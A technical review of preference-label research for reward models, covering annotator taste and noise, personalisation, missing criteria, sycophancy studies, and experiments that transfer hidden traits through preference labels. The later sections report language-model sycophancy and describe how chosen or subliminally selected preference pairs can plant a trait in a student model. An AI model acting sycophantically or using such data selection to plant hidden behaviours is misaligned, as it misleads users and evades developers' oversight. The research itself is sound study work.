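This is their earlier regression, except that each annotator has a personal weight β_a on the feature. These weights follow a bell curve with mean β and standard deviation τ. If τ were zero, all annotators would give the feature the same weight.

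The researchers first ran a separate regression for each annotator, then pooled the results. The raw estimates exaggerate individual differences because two people with the same true weight get different estimates by chance. The pooling step uses each estimate's standard error to remove this extra spread. Occasion noise makes the individual estimates less precise but doesn't count as taste. An annotator's many choices between prose and lists therefore help separate taste from occasion noise, much as repeated labels on one pair would.

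Prose instead of lists was by far the most divisive feature, with a τ of 0.42. The next highest was 0.22:

| Feature | Average weight β | Spread between annotators τ | Share leaning the other way under a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, not an itemised list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Direct, practical suggestions | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
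| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflection | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |

Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs to lists. This matches the 19% in the table apart from rounding, so the estimate seems to come from the fitted curve rather than a count of people. The share could be different if the true distribution had two peaks, with a small group of annotators who strongly prefer prose.

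When an answer has one standard deviation more of the prose feature, the average annotator's odds of choosing it fall by 31%. The odds rise by 5% for an annotator one τ above the average and fall by 55% for an annotator one τ below. So the typical disagreement is between people who dislike prose strongly and people who hardly mind it. The pattern is clearer for direct, practical suggestions, where annotators differ a good deal in how much they want them but nearly all have a preference in the same direction.

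The ranking of features is fairly stable. When the researchers split the annotators at random and estimated τ separately in each half, the rankings of 31 features had a correlation of 0.77. However, τ may not measure only taste. Annotators in Community Alignment started their own conversations, so a difference in topics could look like a difference in taste. For example, someone who asked for packing lists would have had more reason to prefer bullet points than someone who asked about grief. Comparing annotators on the same prompts, or adding an interaction between the feature and the topic, would help separate taste from topic.

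### How much one personal weight adds

Movva and colleagues next tested whether personal weights improve predictions. They fitted a pooled model to the less active annotators. Then, for each more active annotator, they adjusted only the weight on prose, using up to 16 of that person's conversations, and predicted the choices in the rest. AUC rose by up to 1.1%. The improvement grew with the number of conversations, and was faster at first when they chose examples that differed strongly in format.

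A gain this small is about what the spread of weights would lead us to expect. When a choice is close to 50–50, knowing a person's exact weight would explain an extra (0.42 / 2)², or about 4.4%, of the variance in the labels. But 16 conversations don't reveal the exact weight. If each provides one label on a close pair, the estimate has a sampling variance of about 0.25, compared with 0.42² ≈ 0.18 for the real differences between people. The model can then recover only

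0.18 / (0.18 + 0.25) ≈ 42%

of those differences, which would add less than two points of explained variance. Raising the features' AUC from 0.687 to 0.698 adds about 1.3 points under the earlier bell-curve assumption.

The result is good evidence that some annotators consistently differ from others in how they weigh prose, since their earlier choices helped to predict later ones. It doesn't show that taste is a small part of the residual, because the test personalised only the weight on prose and left the others at their pooled values. If the other 30 features had a typical τ of 0.12, near the middle of the reported range, knowing everyone's exact weights on them would explain up to about 11% more of the variance, over twice as much as prose. The figure would be lower if the features overlap. Taste may therefore be spread over many features, each of which is hardly worth learning on its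 own.

The test also does not cover tastes that none of the features describe. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that black-box personalisation may produce larger gains. They deliberately limited their own personalisation because adapting an answer's format to the user seems harmless, while adapting its politics could create an echo chamber.

### Groups and individuals

When a personalised model beats a pooled one, the improvement may come from knowing which group someone belongs to rather than from anything particular to that person. The variance budget can separate the two. Let B_g be the agreement rate between two different people from the same group. Then

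group part = 2(B_g − B), individual part = 2(W − B_g)

In the earlier budget, B was 65% and W was 80%, which left 30% of the variance for stable personal preferences. If two people from the same country agreed 67% of the time, country would account for 4% of the variance and individual differences within countries for 26%.

In one experiment by Chidambaram and colleagues, accounting for group membership improved predictions only slightly. They simulated annotators from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan by drawing each answer to an opinion question at random from a distribution based on real national polls. A pooled model predicted 73.0% of choices, averaged over the four countries. Separate models for each country reached 74.0%, and a method that inferred people's types from 32 choices each reached 73.5%. The simulated annotators had no individual tastes, so the experiment doesn't measure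 how much a real person's history would add.

Demographic traits also explained little of the variance in the PluriHarms ratings. Online communities may be more informative than demographic groups, because people join them for a shared interest or style. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) studied 45 Reddit communities with a model that predicted which of two comments received more net votes. The model used nine attributes for style and social norms, such as humour and politeness, and ten for basic human values, such as tradition and achievement.

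A large language model rewrote comments to change one attribute, such as formality, while keeping their meaning. Small models learned from these rewrites to score each attribute, and the main model learned how much weight to give each one in each context. Verbosity correlated positively with votes in a community for expert answers about history (0.12) but negatively in one for animated images (−0.06).

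*PrefPalette* predicted 84.9% of outcomes, compared with 83.7% for the best earlier method. The paper also reports a 46.6% improvement over GPT-4o, but that is relative to GPT-4o's score of 57.9%, and GPT-4o hadn't trained on the votes. Without attributes, the model scored 83.7%, so the attributes added 1.2 points. Measuring the gain from knowing the community would require a different comparison, between the same model with and without that information.

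Votes on Reddit also depend on things other than the text. A standard reward model scored 80.9%, and the earlier method, which added information about when people posted, scored 2.8 points higher. Timing therefore seems to have helped more than all 19 attributes, perhaps because early comments get more readers. The accuracy of *PrefPalette* fell to 69.3% when the researchers trained it on data from 2022 and tested it on data from January 2023. Tastes are unlikely to have changed that much within a month or so. Accuracy may have been higher on the ordinary test because its pairs shared discussions or even comments with the training pairs.

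Net votes reveal little about individual taste because they combine the choices of everyone who voted. A comment with a small lead could have divided its readers or left most of them indifferent.

### Learning from a person's history

Two other approaches model individuals directly. *Low-rank* reward models give everyone the same few basic reward functions and each person a short set of weights for combining them. Using few weights reduces the data needed from each person, since each weight requires at least one comparison. A separate weight for each of the 1,536 numbers in a text embedding would need at least 1,536 comparisons per person, while a mixture of five functions could in principle need as few as five. However, the model can't represent a taste that no combination of the shared functions can produce.

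Variational reward models use a few of a person's earlier choices to estimate a probability distribution over possible tastes, then use that distribution to adjust the scores. Li and colleagues point out that the original tests of this method used small, synthetic evaluation sets. Synthetic users usually have clear, unwavering tastes, so a gain measured on them shows that the method can find differences in taste, but not how large those differences are in real annotators.

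People's labeling histories are often short. PRISM asked each participant for six conversations, fewer than half of the 16 that produced the largest gain in Community Alignment. A fair test of individual taste would compare three models on the same new choices: one trained on pooled data, one also given the person's group, and one also given the person's earlier labels. A useful control would be to shuffle the histories among people in the same group. If another group member's history helped just as much, the gain would come from having more data about the group.

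### Criteria without people

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) report much higher accuracy in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*. They built a leaderboard that ranks language models by criteria the user chooses, such as concise or detailed answers. They used 10,794 comparisons of answers to subjective prompts from Chatbot Arena. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote one set of criteria that would favour answer A and another that would favour answer B. A small model trained to pick the answer that fits a given set was correct about 95% of the time on average. Existing reward models, which were given no criteria, predicted between 60% and 69% of the original votes.

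The jump from 69% to 95% doesn't measure taste, because GPT-4o wrote the criteria from the same two answers the model later had to choose between, so the criteria indicate which answer to pick. The model was also about 97% accurate whether the criteria supported the voter's choice or the opposite one. This shows it can follow a stated preference, which is useful for a leaderboard, but it had no information about what any particular voter preferred.

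Jia and colleagues also conclude from the reward models' limit of about 70% that people have no unified preference on subjective questions. But the limit could equally arise because people share the same leanings but waver, or because the reward models miss something. Their other evidence is that the criteria for winning and losing answers didn't form two separate clusters. This evidence is weak because a clustering algorithm groups texts by similarity, so it may separate criteria about tone from criteria about structure, regardless of which answer won.

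### When everyone rates everything

Researchers can measure taste more directly with a *crossed* design, in which every annotator judges every item. They can then split the variance in the ratings into *variance components*:

rating = overall mean + item + annotator + item × annotator + noise

The item component reflects how much people agree that some items are better than others. The annotator component reflects leniency, since some people give high scores to everything. The item × annotator interaction is one person's particular liking for one item, and it corresponds to taste if it is stable. With only one rating per person and item, the interaction can't be separated from noise. Having people rate the items again helps separate them, because the interaction stays the same and the noise changes.

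*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated ratings of 120 short texts by three language models. Each model rated every text five times with each of four prompts. Agreement between repeated runs with the same model and prompt was about 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 once differences between models and prompts counted as sources of error. The largest of these sources was that the models ranked the texts differently. Repeated runs alone would not have revealed this, because each model was consistent with itself.

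Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, used a crossed design with people. Eight language models summarised 290 Bangla sentences in emojis, and three fluent speakers rated how well each summary captured the sentence's emotion. That gave 6,960 ratings with none missing. The paper reports four of the components below, and its other statistics imply the remaining two:

| Component | Share of variance | Effect on a choice between two summaries of one sentence |
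|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 29.1% | None, since leniency raises both scores |
| Sentence × annotator | 22.9% | None, since it also raises both scores |
| Sentence | 7.3% | None |
| Sentence × model | about 4.6% | A preference that annotators share |
| Model × annotator | about 3.5% | One person's liking for a model's style |
| Residual | 32.6% | One person's reaction to a particular summary, mixed with noise |

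The 22.9% describes how generously one person rates all eight summaries of a sentence. It would cancel out in a preference pair, so comparing it with the 7.3% for shared judgment doesn't show that taste is three times as important. The residual makes up 80% of the components that would affect a choice. It would include any taste for particular summaries, but nobody rated the same summary twice, so we can't tell how much of the residual is noise.

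One identifiable difference between the three annotators was how emojis affected their ratings. Each extra emoji raised one person's rating by 0.33 points and another's by 0.09, but had no significant effect on the third's. These are individual slopes like those in Community Alignment, but three people are too few to estimate how much the slopes vary from person to person. If the slopes are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation based on three values runs from about half to six times the estimate.

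Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that ranking the eight models reliably would take 27 annotators, and that three could never do it, however many sentences they rated. With the existing panel, Claude 3 Haiku ranked first or last depending on which annotator they left out. Similarly, a preference dataset that relies on a few very productive annotators may contain hundreds of thousands of labels and still reflect only those few people's taste.

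### Private and shared taste

Averaging hides individual differences in taste, a problem that psychologists who study beauty have also long faced. When many people rate faces for attractiveness, the average ratings of two large groups can agree almost perfectly even when individuals' tastes differ. If the ratings of any two people have a correlation of only 0.3, the average of 30 people's ratings still has a reliability of 0.93.

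Johannes Hönekopp addressed this in *Once More: Is Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2006) by having people rate the same faces more than once. The repeats separated stable private taste from noise, and private taste turned out to matter about as much as shared taste. For preference pairs, the equivalent measure is the personal part divided by everything stable:

private share = 2(W − B) / (2W − 1)

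With the earlier values of 65% for B and 80% for W, the private share is 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%. Those values were invented, so the match with faces is a coincidence. The private share also varies with the material. In later research by Edward Vessel and colleagues, people agreed less about artworks and buildings than about faces and landscapes. Similarly, people may disagree more about a chatbot's poem than about its explanation of how to reset a router.

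No public dataset of AI answers seems to measure both B and W on the same pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has repeated judgments, but each participant judged answers to their own queries. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several annotators per pair but no published repeats. Saravanan and colleagues provide only synthetic data with their proofs.

The missing study could be small. Two annotators would judge each of 500 randomly chosen pairs, and one of them would judge the pair again a few weeks later. If two annotators agree around 65% of the time (B) and an annotator repeats their own earlier choice around 80% of the time (W), researchers could use these 1,500 labels to estimate the personal part of the variance to within about 11 percentage points. With 2,000 pairs and 6,000 labels, the margin would be about 5.5 points. Both margins assume enough annotators that no one person supplies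 a large share of the labels. Researchers could then add each annotator's country, earlier labels and stated preferences to a model, and see how much of the personal part each factor predicts.

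## Shared criteria that the attribute list leaves out

If annotators share a criterion that the attribute list leaves out, they will agree more often than chance on pairs where the attribute model predicts no clear winner. A researcher can check for this by collecting labels from two annotators on pairs where the model gives each option about a 50% chance of being preferred. If the list is complete and well scored, the two annotators should agree on about half of these pairs. If they agree on 70%, then 2 × 0.70 − 1, or 40%, of the variance in those labels comes from shared preferences that the model doesn't capture.

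When people agree on a preference that the listed attributes don't predict, the cause may be a missing criterion, badly scored attributes or a formula that is too simple. Taste and occasion noise can't produce this pattern, because they make people disagree. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) addresses the formula problem by allowing any rule under which a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall verdict. Even so, no function of the criteria scores could explain a large amount of the variability in real evaluations. Some of that variability may be noise, so to find out whether a criterion is missing and what it is, researchers can collect pairs in which the known attributes are equal or search the labels for new attributes.

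### Pairs that match on the obvious attributes

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried to compare texts that match on the obvious attributes. Their dataset, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in eight genres, from poems and scripts to product reviews. They released it in October 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026. Twenty language models wrote five texts for each prompt, and an automatic filter removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. The researchers say the two texts in each pair match in correctness and length, so any preference should come from creativity, style or emotional effect.

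They then tested seven existing reward models. Four were standard models, which give a score directly, and three wrote out their reasoning before scoring.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Standard | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Standard | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Standard | 46.8% | 51.2% |
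| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The standard models averaged 52.7% across both languages, barely better than guessing. Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect errors, and that judging writing may require explicit reasoning.

The evidence that reasoning helps comes from one model, which scored 81.8% in English. The three reasoning models together averaged 67.0% in English and 62.1% in Chinese, and one standard model did as well in English as the larger DeepSeek model. Reasoning didn't reliably help LLM judges either. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, got 48.1% of the English pairs right, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which isn't a reasoning model, got 68.7%. Something else about the best model, such as its training data, may explain its success.

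One row of the results is also probably a mistaken copy of another. AceMath, a reward model for mathematics, and Skywork-Gemma, a general one almost four times its size, have the same English accuracy in seven of the eight genres and the same average. Leaving out one of the two raises the standard models' average only to 53.5%, so the main result doesn't depend on this error.

The reported differences between genres are less reliable. Ying and colleagues take the range of scores on Chinese poetry, which starts at 18.2%, as a sign that models rely on brittle, genre-specific rules. But 18.2% is 2 out of 11, and nearly all the other Chinese poetry scores are also multiples of 1/11. With only 11 pairs, a model that guessed at random would score below 30% or above 70% almost a quarter of the time.

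The preferred English texts are also longer, averaging 1,450 words against 840 for the rejected ones. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, because some of the preferred texts are extremely long. If the lengths are roughly log-normal, a rule that always picks the longer text would choose the preferred one 57–60% of the time. That is better than the average standard reward model, but far below 81.8%.

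These pairs also make it hard to tell how much people agree about writing. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. The first rule excludes few pairs, since two of the three will always agree unless someone scores the texts equally. The one-point minimum excludes more, and the remaining English pairs are clear cases, with average scores of 2.9 and 1.6.

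More importantly, the annotators were taught their standard. They had eight hours of training, discussed 50 practice examples and worked from a written rubric. It reserves the top score for original, engaging work and marks down rigid templates, such as a subheading at the start of every paragraph. The rubric therefore already named the shared criterion, as one attribute or several, and an attribute model built from it might predict the labels well. The benchmark does show that most reward models miss a standard that trained people can apply, and that at least one model can largely follow it. To look for a criterion that nobody has named, researchers would need texts of equal length and annotators who work without a rubric.

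### How much a longer search would find

Searching the labels avoids the need for perfect matching, but a search can find only the criteria its method can propose. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to estimate the value of the criteria they hadn't found. They used real-world judgments of texts instead of pairs of AI answers. Their 42 tasks include predicting which stories Reddit users upvote, which papers a conference accepts and which code changes a project adopts. Four search methods proposed criteria, and programs and LLM judges scored the texts on them. For comparison, they used a language model fine-tuned on the full texts.

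For story upvotes, 8 criteria gave an AUC of 0.607 and 144 criteria gave 0.665, while the comparator reached 0.792. The explained share with the long list is 0.165 / 0.292, or 57%. To judge whether further searching would help, the researchers used a formula from ecology, where similar methods estimate how many species nobody has seen yet:

value still to be found ≈ G × μ / (1 − μ)

G is the gain from the latest round of searching, and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. Suppose the latest round added 0.004 to the AUC and 40% of its proposals were new. If each later round adds 40% as much as the one before, the later rounds add 0.004 × 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.003, in total. For the stories, the estimated limit on the AUC was 0.668, so hundreds more criteria of the same kind would hardly raise it.

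This estimate assumes that important criteria are usually found early. A rare but important criterion could be an exception, but to close the gap on its own it would have to add about 0.12, twice the gain from going from 8 criteria to 144.

Spangher and colleagues also tested other explanations for the gap between the comparator and the criteria. Using decision trees and other flexible models to combine the criteria scores didn't improve the predictions, and fitting separate models to different kinds of story didn't close the gap. Part of the comparator's lead came from clues unrelated to writing quality. Removing their influence lowered its AUC to about 0.74, but much of the gap remained. When the two predicted different preferences between stories written for the same prompt, the comparator matched readers' choices about one and a half times as often as the criteria did.

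This is good evidence that people share preferences a long list doesn't capture, but not that those preferences have no name. Two people compared texts on which the comparator did much better than the criteria with texts on which it didn't. In 62% of the texts they noticed something in the writing itself, mostly clarity or a twist. In 22% they noticed something relative to other texts, mostly novelty. Clarity, surprise and novelty are ordinary words that anyone might put on a list, so LLM judges may simply score them badly. Novelty is especially hard to score from one story, because the story doesn't show how many others have the same plot. The comparator has trained on thousands of stories.

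### A penalty for refusing

Searches have also found criteria that are easy to name and developers would want to know about. On Chatbot Arena, Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowers an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points when length is held equal, the largest effect in that dataset. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one answer typically refused a sexual or otherwise harmful request and the other complied, and voters almost always chose the one that complied. They also favoured explicit sexual content in pairs where neither answer refused.

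A preference for answers that engage with violent or illegal requests can be described with existing concepts, but it is easy to leave off a list of qualities that make an answer good. Inverse Constitutional AI, which uses a language model to propose principles, did not find it. In HH-RLHF the preference reverses, and engaging with such requests lowers an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. A developer who combines HH-RLHF with the dataset that shows this preference therefore trains on conflicting judgments.

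The feature's name fits the extreme cases better than the rest. The feature is active in 16% of all pairs, but an LLM judge found an explicit refusal in only 8.8% of all pairs. So at least 45% of the pairs where it is active contain no explicit refusal, and the 31 points measure something broader than the name suggests.

To see whether these labels affect a reward model, Movva and colleagues flipped up to 1,000 of them, starting with the pairs where the feature was strongest, and trained Llama-3.2-3B on the modified data. They tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. With the original labels, the reward model scored only 8.9%, because it had learned to score unsafe answers above safe ones. With 1,000 labels flipped, it scored 46.2%, and its accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, stayed about the same.

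The raw data contained roughly 240,000 comparisons, so a small fraction of the labels had a large effect. Flipping those labels also moved 16 of 30 language models on the leaderboard by at least 50 rating points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gaining 112.

Flipping a label teaches the opposite preference rather than removing the original one. The researchers could have deleted the 1,000 pairs instead to see how the reward model scores refusals when trained without the clearest examples. Some of the refusals that voters rejected may also have been unnecessary, so flipping those labels could make a model too cautious.

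### When one attribute stands in for another

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise environmental sustainability are 34 percentage points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues doubt that this means the annotators don't care about the environment, partly because 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically left or centre, but mostly because of the content of the answers.

One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. The winning answer suggested a classic black tuxedo, while the losing one said that sustainability should come first and recommended renting or buying second-hand. Another user wanted to build their first website, and the losing answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Even annotators who care deeply about the climate could reject both losing answers because they didn't address the users' requests.

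The dataset's design probably made such answers common, because asking a model for diverse values encourages it to bring one up whether or not the user did. If sustainability appears mainly where it is irrelevant, an attribute model can't separate annotators' dislike of the topic from their dislike of irrelevance. It then gives "mentions sustainability" a large negative weight, even if annotators are responding to whether the answer helps with the question.

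A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalize sustainability itself and mark down a good answer about composting. To find out which criterion annotators are using, researchers could add prompts that ask about sustainability. The penalty should remain on those prompts if annotators dislike the topic, but disappear or reverse if they dislike irrelevant advice. If irrelevance is the reason, other unrequested themes should carry a similar penalty. Annotators also marked down answers that offered spiritual reflections instead of practical details, which gives this explanation some support.

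Irrelevance may not explain the whole sustainability penalty. Its size varied significantly with the annotators' politics and country, which suggests that some of them react to the topic itself. But the annotators chose their own topics, so some of the difference may come from what they asked about.

### Whether human labels reward sycophancy

Agreement with the user raises a similar problem. In a 2023 regression, Sharma and colleagues found that answers matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred. Many researchers have since blamed preference data for *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear. Two papers from 2026 challenge that explanation.

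Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. They used an LLM judge to rate how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim and to assess whether the claim was valid. The last three columns below show how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

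| Dataset | Both answers equally agreeable | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 39.6% | +10.6 points | +14.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | +8.6 points | +14.2 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 69.8% | +1.5 points | +4.1 points | −2.3 points |

Overall, agreement with the user is a weak predictor of which answer people prefer. A rule that picked the answer that agreed more with the user, and flipped a coin on ties, would match the human choice between 51% and 55% of the time. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the preference for agreement is stronger when the user makes a valid factual claim than when they make an invalid moral one. Part of the apparent preference for flattery is therefore probably a preference for correct answers.

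Chatbot Arena doesn't fit this account as well. Its voters favoured agreement most when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, which is where a developer would least want it. The 23.4-point figure may be imprecise, because the researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and one with about 100 would have a margin of error of about 15 points. Even so, the result supports the narrower claim that some groups of annotators reward inappropriate agreement in some situations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these labels, so they can't say how much sycophancy a model would learn from them.

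*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Before preference training, the models went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. After that stage, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Averaged over all nine, it made almost no difference.

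Three of the four increases were in OLMo 3, whose score rose on every test. The effect of preference training may therefore depend on the data used. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that other language models wrote much of the material for supervised fine-tuning. Those models had been through preference training themselves and could have passed on sycophancy learned from it.

The study provides less evidence about human labels than its title suggests. A GPT model judged the answers used to build Tülu 3's preference pairs. OLMo 3's pairs came from a similar process and from a rule that always selects the answer from the larger of two models. For these two models at least, the results show what preference training added, but not what the models would have learned from human choices.

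### Traits that no single pair shows

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in OLMo 3. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?" It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards. Yang and colleagues' test may have left less room for an increase, because their longer and more forceful rebuttals made OLMo 3 give way about 60% of the time even before preference training.

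The preference data contain nothing that obviously teaches this. Only 4% of the pairs have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs. Scoring each answer for agreement would even suggest the opposite, since the preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one answer accepted a user's false premise, that answer was preferred in just 10.6% of cases.

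The explanation seems to lie in who wrote the answers. In about half of the dataset, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Let p_C(y) be the probability that the larger model would write answer y, and p_R(y) the probability that the smaller one would. The score that best explains such labels is

r(y) = ln( p_C(y) / p_R(y) )

This measure is high for anything more typical of the larger model. Training on it makes the student more like the larger model in general, including its habits in situations absent from the data. Qwen3-32B gave way to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. A student trained on these pairs alone gave way 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed.

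Across 15 pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' sycophancy explained 76% of the variance in the student's sycophancy. Larger models tended to be more sycophantic, so the student may be learning a whole set of large-model traits rather than sycophancy in particular, though the result is much the same for a developer.

Blank and colleagues couldn't remove the sycophancy by filtering. They ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between the two answers, as represented inside the model, resembled the change that training had caused. Removing the top 60,000 of 260,000 pairs made no real difference, although the same method had worked well on another unwanted behaviour with half as many removals. Training on 75,000 pairs was enough to produce the full effect, so they conclude that a developer could remove over 70% of the dataset without weakening it. That figure depends on which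 pairs remain, because all 75,000 came from the part written by the two Qwen models, which causes most of the sycophancy. A random 75,000 from the whole dataset would include only about 36,000 pairs from that part.

Other experiments deliberately hide a trait in preference data. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a neutral model wrote number sequences and a copy of it acted as the judge. For each prompt, the researchers measured how much an instruction to love cats changed the probability that the judge assigned to each of five sequences. They labelled the sequence that gained the most probability as preferred and the one that gained the least as rejected. Training on these pairs made the neutral model more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, and swapping the labels made it less likely to do so. The effect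 was weak for pandas, and the experiment used a single small model.

A method called *logit-linear selection* does something similar with ordinary preference data. It keeps the pairs in which a chosen instruction, such as one describing a personality, most increases a model's preference for the winning answer. Student models trained on these pairs take on the trait, even if a different model was used to select the pairs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) showed that a search over possible instructions, using the whole dataset, can sometimes recover ones that reflect the hidden trait. A signal spread over thousands of pairs may therefore still have a short description, though a method that examines five pairs at a time would probably miss it.

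Human annotators could create a signal like this unintentionally, though they didn't create the one in any of these experiments. If they usually prefer the answers of more capable models, and those models are also more sycophantic, their labels will contain the same contrast as the Qwen pairs. The effect would probably be weaker, because human datasets tend to mix answers from many models. The half of OLMo 3's data with answers from many models produced less than half of the full increase, which suggests that mixing weakens the effect.

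### Testing a proposed criterion

Adding enough attributes can eliminate a large residual, even if the attributes explain nothing. With 1,000 labels, for example, 1,000 attributes of the form "is this pair number 17?", one for each pair, predict every label perfectly. In a linear regression on 1,000 labels, 100 attributes with values set by coin flips will appear to explain about 10% of the variance.

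A proposed criterion has to predict labels on pairs that weren't used to find it. Researchers should fix its wording in advance, have someone who can't see the labels score the answers on it, and check whether adding it to the existing attributes improves the predictions. If a criterion explains an extra 2% of the variance, about 400 new pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers who test 100 candidates and correct for the number of tests need about 930 pairs for the same chance.

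Testing an attribute on new pairs from the same source can still mislead researchers. The sustainability attribute would pass this test on Community Alignment because the new pairs would contain the same kind of irrelevant advice. Researchers also need pairs in which the proposed criterion and its likely stand-ins favor different answers. They can write these by editing one property of an answer at a time. For the Paris pair, they could make one version of B that drops the doubtful date but keeps the Eiffel Tower, and another that replaces the date with an equally long fact that nobody disputes. Both changes should win votes for B if people object to doubtful dates, but only the deletion should if they object to any detail they didn't ask for.

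## What reward models do with the residual

A reward model gives each answer one score, regardless of who asked the question or labelled the pair. If 70% of the labels on a pair favour answer A, the model fits them best when A scores ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher than answer B. Random errors and differences in taste both pull the predicted probability towards 50%, and the scores don't show which one did.

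Criteria that annotators share move the labels in one direction, so a reward model that can detect such a criterion in the text will learn it, whether or not the developer wanted it. Movva and colleagues found one such criterion on Chatbot Arena, where users penalized refusals.

### How much random error a model tolerates

Suppose that accidents swap each label with probability ε. A preference that would have had probability p then appears in the data as

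p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε) p

With ε = 0.3, a 90% preference looks like a 66% preference, and the best-fitting lead shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.66. The favourite stays above 50% for any ε below one half, so with enough labels the model still ranks the pair correctly. But the distance from 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so measuring it with the same relative precision takes roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, or about six times as many when ε = 0.3.

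Experiments broadly support this. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, the model kept at least 88% of its peak accuracy in 14 of 16 cases. But guessing already gives 50% accuracy, so a model that fell from a peak of 70% to 63% would keep 90% of its peak accuracy while losing about a third of its gain over guessing. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated labels, flipping labels also reduced the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086, because the original model had been overconfident.

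Wrong labels can damage a reward model's scores while barely lowering its accuracy. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) swapped labels in HH-RLHF and measured the preferred answer's average lead in score. Swapping 16% of the labels halved this lead for a small model, and swapping 33% halved it for a larger one. With 10% swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The models also relied more on length. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were swapped, which left the labels with no information.

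Wu then used each damaged model to pick the best of up to 64 answers. Every model, even the one trained on pure noise, scored its picks higher when it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress. But a reward model trained on the original labels scored the noise-trained model's picks no higher than randomly chosen answers. That reward model had also learned from HH-RLHF, so the test doesn't show how people would have rated the picks.

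Which labels are wrong also matters. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads, the signal was nearly destroyed, but swapping the 30% with the largest leads left it mostly intact. This is a concern because people probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs. However, Wu swapped all of the close pairs, while annotators who can't decide would reverse only about half of them.

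*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a more natural pattern of errors by drawing 300,000 simulated labels from the Bradley–Terry model. About a third differed from what noiseless annotators would have chosen. Performance still followed the same trend as with noiseless labels, although the fit was slightly looser and the theory predicts the trend only for larger numbers of comparisons. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained on HelpSteer2 with half its labels replaced at random scored 75.7% on RewardBench, compared with 53.2% when all were random.

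At a 50% flip rate, no method can learn anything from the labels. *PaTaRM* (2025) describes a reward model that still beat an ordinary Bradley–Terry model at this rate by preserving what it had learned before training on those labels.

These experiments add errors to labels that already contain some. Wu's 50 participants agreed with the published HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, and Wu cites 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators. If both groups judged alike, 63% agreement would imply a maximum accuracy between 63% and 75%. The 72% that a large reward model reached on this dataset falls within that range, but the 83% that Oprea and Bâra reported is above it. The maximum could be higher if the annotators agreed more with each other than with the researchers.

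### How one score combines many people

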